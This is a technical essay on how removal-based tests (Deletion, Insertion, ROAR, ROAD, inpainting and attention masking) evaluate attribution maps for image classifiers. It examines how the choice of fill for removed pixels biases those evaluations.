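A good fill should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network, and Picard and colleagues tried to measure both. They used the size of the logits to measure how much information a fill removes. They reasoned that recognisable content produces strong activations, which lead to large logits, so the logits should shrink as a fill removes that content.

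For the second, they compare the altered image with the training images as the network represents them. Let $h(x)$ be the network's internal features for image $x$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training images. The out-of-distribution score is the distance to the nearest one:

$$d(x) = \min_j \lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert.$$

Comparing images by a model's features is more useful than comparing their pixels. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values but may hardly affect the features, while adding a faint pattern can change the features a lot and the pixel values only slightly.

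None of the existing fills, including uniform and Gaussian noise, did well on both measures. The fills that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

Other evidence suggests that noise is one of the harsher replacements. In the comparison by Samek and colleagues, noise removed more information than blur or an average colour, but also did more damage when it covered irrelevant squares. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes images as clearly out of distribution even when their replacement pixels are drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the surrounding pixels, and plain noise is not fitted to its surroundings at all.

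Both measures have weaknesses. Adding the same amount to every logit changes their size but not the probabilities. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, −1 and −1, although the second set has a lower average. A fill can therefore appear to remove information without making the network less certain.

The distance measure favours images that produce weak features. If an image made every feature zero, its distance would equal the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set, however strange the image looked. Its logits would also be small, because only the last layer's constant terms would remain. An image that suppresses the network's features therefore does well on both measures, and Picard and colleagues designed their own fill to do this.

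### Why Insertion rankings look stable

The distance measure may also explain why changing the fill on a ResNet50 rearranged the Deletion rankings but had much less effect on Insertion. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the Deletion score came from images close to the original photograph.

This follows from the shapes of the curves. A good map makes the Deletion score fall early, so most of the total comes from steps where few pixels have been replaced. In Insertion, a good map makes the score rise early and stay high through many steps where much of the image is still fill.

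According to Picard and colleagues, Insertion gives the highest score to whichever map returns the network to familiar images in the fewest steps. Almost every fill starts the network on an unfamiliar image, so the same maps tend to score best whichever fill is used. The ranking is stable, but it may mostly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images.

The figure of 80% describes where a score comes from, which isn't necessarily where two maps differ. These invented Deletion scores illustrate the problem:

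| Pixels replaced | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |

Map A gets 90% of its total from the first two steps, but those steps account for only 43% of the gap between the maps, so most of the evidence that A is better comes from more heavily altered images. Judging how much a ranking depends on unfamiliar images requires knowing which steps produce the gaps, which the 80% figure doesn't show.

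Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, suggest a simpler reason why some methods do well on Insertion. They compared their method, HSIC, with RISE on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The HSIC maps are sharp, while the RISE maps are more spread out.

| Network | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, HSIC | Insertion, RISE | Insertion, HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.114 | 0.105 | 0.554 | 0.481 |
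| VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.485 | 0.395 |
| EfficientNet | 0.113 | 0.094 | 0.439 | 0.366 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.115 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.392 |

With all four networks, HSIC scored best on Deletion and RISE scored best on Insertion. Novello and colleagues think Deletion favours maps that pinpoint the most important region, because removing that region lowers the score quickly. Insertion starts with no photograph, so a broader map helps by also bringing in secondary evidence.

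This could also explain the stable rankings, because a map is equally spread out whichever fill is used. It fits the explanation from Picard and colleagues, since restoring a broad, connected region may be the quickest way to make an image look familiar. Smoothing all the maps to the same degree before running Insertion would show how much of the stability comes from their shape.

The fill affects Insertion more with the vision transformer, which gives some support to the explanation based on familiarity. Jain and colleagues found that transformers cope better with partly missing images. If so, getting back to a familiar image quickly should matter less, and the content of the fill should matter more.

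### Is the comparison fair if every method gets the same fill?

One defence of removal tests is that the score itself doesn't need to be meaningful. A researcher deciding which of two maps is better can use the same fill for both, and any damage from the fill should affect them equally.

Hase and colleagues oppose out-of-distribution tests, but they make a related point. For one trained network, the score fell because certain pixels were replaced. Asking what would have happened if the network had been trained on such images means asking about a different network. The test therefore correctly measures something narrow, which is how this network responds when this fill covers these pixels.

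To see when the damage cancels out, split the drop in score for a map into $I$, the part due to lost information, and $A$, the part due to the unnatural image. The difference between two maps is then

$$(I_1 + A_1) - (I_2 + A_2) = (I_1 - I_2) + (A_1 - A_2).$$

If $A$ depends only on the fill and the number of pixels replaced, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is fair.

But $A$ can also depend on which pixels the map selects. Suppose two maps each select 100 pixels, and the fill is the same. If the first selects a solid 10 by 10 block, the boundary between photograph and fill is an artificial edge 40 pixel sides long. If the second selects 100 isolated pixels, that edge is 400 sides long.

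*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) argues that, for a given image, one can find masks that produce unexpected outputs with many kinds of fill, including average colours and noise. An attribution method that searches for influential masks may select these and highlight irrelevant pixels. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) cites an argument that some methods score well because they trigger such artifacts rather than because they describe the model faithfully.

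Text experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make high scores easier to get. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, a random search found words whose removal lowered the confidence of ordinary models by an average of 56 points, compared with 32 points for models that had also trained on texts with missing words. The 24-point gap is large, but it isn't a pure measure of artifacts because the models are different.

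Even if the damage is equal, a harsh fill can make maps almost impossible to distinguish in the test, which may be why all four maps looked alike on the ResNet50. A random ranking can reveal this problem, but not whether one method benefits from a more disruptive pattern of pixels.

In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung tried to measure the damage from the fill directly. They filled removed pixels with a strong blur and recorded how much a ResNet50's accuracy fell when they removed the most relevant pixels first ($F$) and when they removed the least relevant first ($U$). The least relevant pixels should contain little information, so $U$ is a rough upper limit on the damage.

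The two orders select different patterns of pixels, though, and may cause different amounts of damage. To correct for this, they repeated both tests with maps from other, randomly chosen photographs. A borrowed map has no information about which pixels matter in the new photograph, so both orders should remove about the same amount of information. Any remaining difference between the borrowed scores, $F^s - U^s$, should come from the patterns. This gives

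$$A \le U + (F^s - U^s).$$

If $F = 0.15$, $U = 0.01$, $F^s = 0.06$ and $U^s = 0.05$, the damage is at most 0.02, and lost information accounts for between 0.13 and 0.15 of the drop. This method would clearly beat another whose total drop was 0.10.

In their experiments, the limits were small enough that the methods could still be ranked. With 20% of the pixels blurred, all four methods beat a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did best. With 40% blurred, SmoothGrad and a variant that squares the gradients were too close to separate. The unnatural images still allowed a useful comparison, at least for this network and this fill.

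The result may not carry over to noise. Blur is a relatively gentle fill, while noise and black squares caused large drops even when they covered the least relevant areas. That would make $U$ large, and the possible range for each method could become too wide to rank the methods. Brocki and Chung also assume that the damage depends on the general pattern of a map and not on how it fits a particular photograph, so their check would miss masks whose effect depends on the details of a single image.

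Adding borrowed maps to a noise test would still be useful, because they are as smooth or as speckled as the method's other maps, whereas a random ranking scatters pixels everywhere. If a method's own maps score no better than its borrowed ones, the method's score probably comes from the pattern of the removed pixels.

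## Ways to avoid an arbitrary fill

A fill distorts a removal test largely because the network's training images did not contain it. Some researchers therefore train a network on images that contain the fill. Others look for replacement pixels that barely affect the network's output, or remove parts of the image without replacing them.

### Retraining on overwritten images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It goes as follows:

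1. Train a classifier and make an attribution map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked 10% of the pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the overwritten training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the overwritten test images.
5. Do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

If a map is good, new networks trained on the filled images should have low accuracy. The average colour is still an arbitrary choice, but a network trained on images that all contain it is much less likely to classify it as a carton or a crossword puzzle.

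Retraining takes a lot of computation. The researchers made 540 altered datasets to cover three collections of photographs and both removal orders, and trained five ResNet50 networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The table shows the accuracy in per cent after they removed the top-ranked 90% of the pixels. Food 101 is a collection of photographs of dishes.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 |
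|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 |
| Random ranking | 63.53 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 |

The three ordinary methods did worse than chance. The methods in the last two rows, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than any others. Both compute gradients on 15 noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, left accuracy on Food 101 at 83.14%, almost as high as with untouched photographs.

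Hooker and colleagues write that the ordinary methods did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. Their figures show one exception, guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than the random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

The losses also depend on how the researchers ranked the pixels. They used signed scores, so the last 10% of pixels left were those with the most negative scores, which may strongly affect the network's output. When they squared the scores first, the ordinary methods did slightly better than the random ranking.

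### What a new network can hide

Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives that pixel all the credit. ROAR overwrites the pixel and trains a new network, which learns to use the second one, so the accuracy doesn't change. ROAR therefore gives the map a poor score, even though it is correct for the original network.

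Redundancy is a serious problem for images because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) argues that accuracy in ROAR falls only once every relevant pixel is gone, because one remaining pixel can be enough to tell two images apart. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy for Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues accept that redundancy can delay the drop. They test several levels of removal partly so that a sudden fall in accuracy will show the level at which the last copy of some information was removed.

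*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it mostly shows whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns a model's overall accuracy rather than the specific predictions an attribution map is supposed to explain.

Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. That inference is weaker than it sounds. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two pixel rankings that did not depend on the network. One removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area.

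| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, a random rectangle scores better than most attribution methods, even though it contains no information about the classifier. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that select solid regions. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well, since according to Hooker and colleagues they seem to remove whole objects.

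Song and colleagues then took ordinary attribution maps and blurred them. Blurring can't add information about the network. If $A$ is the map, $\tilde A$ the blurred map, $X$ the photograph and $Z$ the network together with the attribution method, then

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Blurring nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

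I don't treat this as proof that the better scores are false. If a map consists of the true importance plus speckle, blurring can cancel some of the speckle and bring the ranking closer to the truth, even though it adds no information. This explanation is harder to apply to the rectangles, because they contain no information about the network.

### The shape of the removed area can reveal the class

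Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR paints a grey patch over it. The network retrained on the altered pictures can tell the side from the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays perfect and the good map gets the worst possible score.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed how much this matters. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the test removed, and $x'$ the overwritten image. Then

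$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side is what a new network can learn about the class from the overwritten image, and it largely determines the ROAR score. The first term on the right is the information the image gives about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask adds once the overwritten image is known.

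If the fill makes the mask easy to see, the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the score. In the left-or-right example, the mask contains one bit, enough to determine the class even though the object is gone. If the fill hides the mask completely, the second and third terms cancel.

To measure how much the masks alone leak about an image's class, researchers trained a network on them without any pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Another small network identified the pixels filled with the average colour almost perfectly.

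The leak may help explain an odd result in the ROAR experiments. On Food 101, networks trained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels from Integrated Gradients reached 82.35% accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom-ranked tenth reached 80.87%. A random tenth gave about 68%. Both the top and bottom pixels may trace the outline of the dish, though another possible reason is that the pixels at the bottom of the ranking have strongly negative scores.

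Rong and colleagues didn't test random noise as a fill. It would probably leak the mask's shape too, because a patch of independent noise stands out against a smooth part of a photograph, even though a single noise pixel can match its neighbours by chance.

### Estimating pixels from their neighbours

Their remedy, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from the eight around it. The four direct neighbours get twice the weight of the four diagonal ones:

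$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in N(p)} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q,$$

where $N(p)$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$ and $D(p)$ the four diagonal ones.

When a neighbour is missing too, its value is another unknown, so the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. For example, two adjacent pixels might be missing, one on each side of a vertical edge with 0.6 everywhere on the left and 0.9 everywhere on the right. The equations for the left pixel $a$ and the right pixel $b$ are $a = 0.55 + b/6$ and $b = 0.70 + a/6$, which give $a \approx 0.69$ and $b \approx 0.81$, so the edge is still there but softer.

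ROAD then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Unlike replacement noise, this noise serves to keep a network from recognising estimated pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least relevant first. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. They did this with and without retraining, and filled the removed pixels with the average colour, ROAD's estimates or the output of GAIN, a generative network that learns to fill in missing values.

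| Dataset and procedure | Average colour | Neighbours plus noise | Generative network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food 101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food 101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, ROAD's fill was a large improvement over the average colour and made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the average colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one attribution method from 3,903 seconds with ROAR to 33 seconds.

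The results on Food 101 are less encouraging. Without retraining, which is how people use ROAD, the agreement between the two orders fell from 0.32 to −0.03. The researchers call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves were very close, so small differences could change the ranking. That is plausible, but it also means the test could barely separate the methods on these larger photographs. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed well, at 0.81 in either order.

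I also doubt that hiding the mask explains all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, a network has no chance to learn which mask shapes go with which class, yet results became more consistent in that case too. The generative network hid the mask even better than ROAD did, but produced less agreement on CIFAR-10. ROAD probably does better partly because its images are smooth and unremarkable, so they don't disturb the network much.

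Smooth estimates also have a drawback. If the removed pixels are scattered, their neighbours remain and the estimates restore most of the picture. On CIFAR-10, removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest by one smoothed version of Integrated Gradients reduced accuracy from about 85% to 44% with the average colour, but only to 68% with ROAD's fill. A solid block is much harder to restore, so ROAD should also give better scores to maps that select solid regions. In experiments by Song and colleagues, blurring the maps improved their ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, which is consistent with this.

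### Making the fill familiar to one network

ROAR trains new networks for every attribution method and every level of removal. It takes less compute to train one network on a mixture of normal and overwritten images and use it for all the maps and tests.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, trained ResNet50 models on five datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, images of the bowel and microscope images of embryos. The models received each batch of images twice, once intact and once altered as in common faithfulness tests, for example with black patches or blur. They then ranked twelve attribution methods on each test image and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the rankings were across images.

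Alpha rose by an average of 0.06 across the datasets and eight tests. The gain increased to 0.07 with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, and to 0.08 when small adversarial changes to the images were also added. These gains are modest, given that perfect agreement is an alpha of 1.

The results vary widely around the average. On the car photographs, training with the altered images and the new loss function raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for a test that dims the highlighted regions, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for the opposite test, which dims everything else. Training with the altered images alone raised alpha by 0.09 among methods such as Occlusion and RISE, but by only 0.003 among gradient-based methods. Occlusion and RISE make their maps by running the network on partly hidden images, so a network that handles such images better may improve the maps as well as the test.

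Accuracy on the altered bird photographs rose from 44.1% to 57.2%, while accuracy on intact ones fell from 76.6% to 74.1%. A higher alpha shows only that the same methods score best on different photographs, not that they are the most faithful. In the experiments of Tomsett and colleagues, for example, the scores consistently favoured an edge detector.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) fine-tuned existing networks on images with deleted patches, and repeated the fine-tuning and the test with three fills: zero, uniform noise between −1 and 1, and a strong blur. The results were very stable across all three. This is some of the most direct evidence that noise can work about as well as other fills once a network has been fine-tuned on it.

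Fine-tuning changes the network under test, but this objection is weaker here than it is for ROAR, where the map describes one network and the score comes from another. After fine-tuning, researchers can make the maps from the same network that they test. It is still uncertain whether the best method for the fine-tuned network is also the best for the original.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* gives evidence that fine-tuning changes the network only slightly. The probability that a ResNet50 gave to the target class changed by 0.049 on average, and randomly chosen parts of the network responded to much the same images before and after fine-tuning. Two networks can give the same probability for different reasons, so this evidence isn't conclusive. The objection doesn't apply if the fine-tuned network is the one used in practice.

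A network trained on images with a few missing pixels may still fail when a test removes half the picture. *F-Fidelity* (2024) therefore fine-tunes the network on random removals up to a fixed share of the image and never removes more than that share in the test. If the limit is 10% and a map highlights 40% of the image, the test removes randomly chosen highlighted pixels, up to 10% of the image.

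Random masks also contain no information about the class, so the network can't learn to infer the label from their shape. Gomez and Mouchère based their masks on the network's own feature maps, which tend to follow the object, so their network may have learned to do this. With a low limit, however, the test never removes a whole object. Because many correlated pixels remain, even a very good map may produce only a small drop.

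### Painting in natural-looking content

A generative model can replace missing pixels with realistic content, a technique called inpainting. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used inpainting instead of grey or blurred regions in three attribution methods, including LIME, because an unnatural fill can itself change the classifier's output. In one of its examples, a classifier's probability fell to 0.003 when an unnatural mask covered only the background and left the car in full view.

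Inpainting has a different problem when used as the fill in a removal test. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow, but the inpainting model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's score barely changes, and the correct map appears to be wrong. If a map selects the dog instead, the inpainting model may replace the dog with snow too, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

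A realistic inpainted image isn't enough to show whether the classifier used a region. Inpainting measures whether the region contains anything that the rest of the picture doesn't already suggest, which can be worth knowing.

Picard and colleagues also show that two very different masks, one of random pixels and one with more structure, can lead to nearly the same picture after inpainting. Both would get about the same Deletion score. The test then mostly measures how well the generative model can reconstruct the scene.

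A generative model can also add details that were not in the original image. In one of Rong and colleagues' examples, GAIN added new patterns to a dog's body, and with 90% of the pixels missing it produced visible artifacts. They chose the simpler estimates from neighbouring pixels partly for this reason and partly because a generative model needs its own training and tuning.

Researchers don't have to guess the replacement pixels if they altered the photograph themselves. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses classifiers with a backdoor, in which a planted pattern triggers a particular answer. The test puts back the clean photograph's pixels in the areas a map highlights. If the map has found the planted pattern, the result is a real photograph again. This gives a clear answer, but it only measures how well a method finds planted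 patterns, which may be easier or harder than finding the evidence a classifier normally uses.

### An empty image designed for one network

Picard and colleagues conclude from the husky example that a fill shouldn't depend on the photograph. They also argue that it should depend on the network, because an image that looks empty to a person can still activate a network's features. So they search for an image that leaves those features inactive.

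They describe the image by its Fourier transform and keep the strengths of the waves, $r$, fixed at the average for the dataset, which helps the result resemble a photograph. Only the phases $\varphi$ can change. Let $f_\ell$ be the network up to its penultimate layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the inverse Fourier transform. The search is then

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi^*}\big).$$

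If the search succeeds, every feature that reaches the last layer is close to zero, and only that layer's constant terms determine the class scores. The resulting image $x^*$ serves as the fill for every photograph. Unlike inpainting, it can't restore snow that was removed from a photograph.

In their comparison, this fill removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training images. They chart the gain but give no figures for it in the text. Some gain was to be expected, since weak features score well on both of their measures. They don't report whether rankings based on this fill are more accurate, which would be more useful to know.

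The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best image. The problem has many local minima, so a different starting point can lead to a different result, and the "empty" image is again partly a matter of chance. Images for different networks look very different, so a researcher comparing two networks would have to use two fills, and couldn't be sure whether a difference in scores came from the networks or the fills.

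The objective also applies only to the complete image. Partway through a removal test, the network receives pieces of $x^*$ next to pieces of a goldfinch, with edges between them. An image that activates no features as a whole may well activate some when it appears in small pieces.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token. In a step called attention, each token receives a weighted average of the others. This calculation works with any number of tokens, so researchers can leave some out without choosing replacement pixels.

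Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the removed squares from the input. Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking, which suppresses the selected patches inside the attention calculation. If $s_j$ is the raw attention score of patch $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a patch that stays and 0 for one that goes, its weight becomes

$$a_j = \frac{m_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_k m_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 after the first one is removed.

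Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled way to remove a patch. In their breast MRI study, it separated the attribution methods from a random ranking more clearly than any of the pixel fills did. It also meets Covert and colleagues' condition that the output must not depend on the missing pixels, provided that the mask applies in every layer. Otherwise, other tokens may already contain information from the removed patch.

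Attention masking does still involve a kind of fill, though a well hidden one. Let $v_j$ be the information that patch $j$ passes on. Removing patch $r$ and rescaling the remaining weights gives

$$\frac{1}{1-a_r}\sum_{j\ne r} a_j v_j = \sum_{j\ne r} a_j v_j + a_r \bar v, \qquad \bar v = \frac{1}{1-a_r}\sum_{j\ne r} a_j v_j,$$

where the $a_j$ are the original weights. The right side is ordinary attention with $v_r$ replaced by $\bar v$, the weighted average of the other patches. So within one attention step, leaving out a patch is the same as filling it with an average of what remains. This is a much more natural value for the network than a black square, and nobody has to choose it, but it isn't neutral in every case. If the rest of the picture is full of snow, the average will be snowy as well.

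The method can remove only whole patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so it can't test fine detail in a map. Tokens also encode their position, so the remaining ones reveal the shape of the gap. Training on complete images doesn't reward a network for using this information, but retraining it on masked images could bring back the leak that Rong and colleagues found. The method also doesn't work on ordinary convolutional networks, because they have no tokens to leave out.

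### Noise and other fills made from the photograph

Noise itself can also be made less arbitrary. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, match it to each photograph. They draw Gaussian noise $N$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and rescale it:

$$N_{\text{matched}} = N \cdot \mathrm{SD}(x) + \mathrm{mean}(x), \qquad x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N_{\text{matched}}.$$

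If the noise matches the mean and standard deviation of the photograph, about two thirds of its values fall between 0.1 and 0.3 for a night scene with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Uniform noise would have a mean of 0.5 and turn every removed region into a bright patch. Matched noise preserves the brightness and contrast but not the texture, because neighbouring noise values are unrelated. In a linear model, it gives the same expected scores as filling with the photograph's mean.

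One method uses noise during training. One network produces the mask $M$, and a ResNet18 learns to classify both the intact photograph and the masked version. The mask serves as the attribution map. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.76% on intact photographs and 68.02% on masked ones, against 70.22% for an ordinary ResNet18. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-100, masking reduced accuracy more, with 67.04% against 75.47%.

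They also ran Insertion and Deletion on 500 ImageNet photographs, with matched noise as the fill. Their masks scored 57.46% on Insertion and 16.01% on Deletion, compared with 57.20% and 18.66% for Occlusion maps of the same classifier. The Insertion scores are practically equal. The advantage on Deletion is larger, but the masks came from training with the same noise the test used as its fill, which is the matching problem again. The study doesn't compare matched noise with any other fill, so we can't tell whether the noise is responsible for any of the results.

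I am more worried about the shape of the masks. One network draws the mask and the other learns to classify the result, and training rewards both for correct answers, so the first network could encode the class in the outline of the noisy area, which the second can easily detect. Strictly speaking, the sufficient evidence for the prediction is then the visible pixels together with that outline, rather than the visible pixels alone, as Formby and colleagues argue. Training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information about the class the outline carries.

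SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, replaces removed areas with a mixture of two altered copies of the photograph instead of noise. One copy is heavily blurred, and the other has strong random distortions such as warping, flipping, swirling and colour shifts. The method searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output when the mixture covers everything outside the mask. The blurred copy keeps the general layout, so large removed areas cause fewer artifacts. The distorted copy stops the search from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur.

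This happens inside the attribution method, so the mixture serves as a reference image. The removal tests in the same paper use other fills. Both copies still contain information from the pixels they replace. A goldfinch may be recognisable after a flip and a change of colour, in which case the mask could leave out part of the bird without changing the output much.
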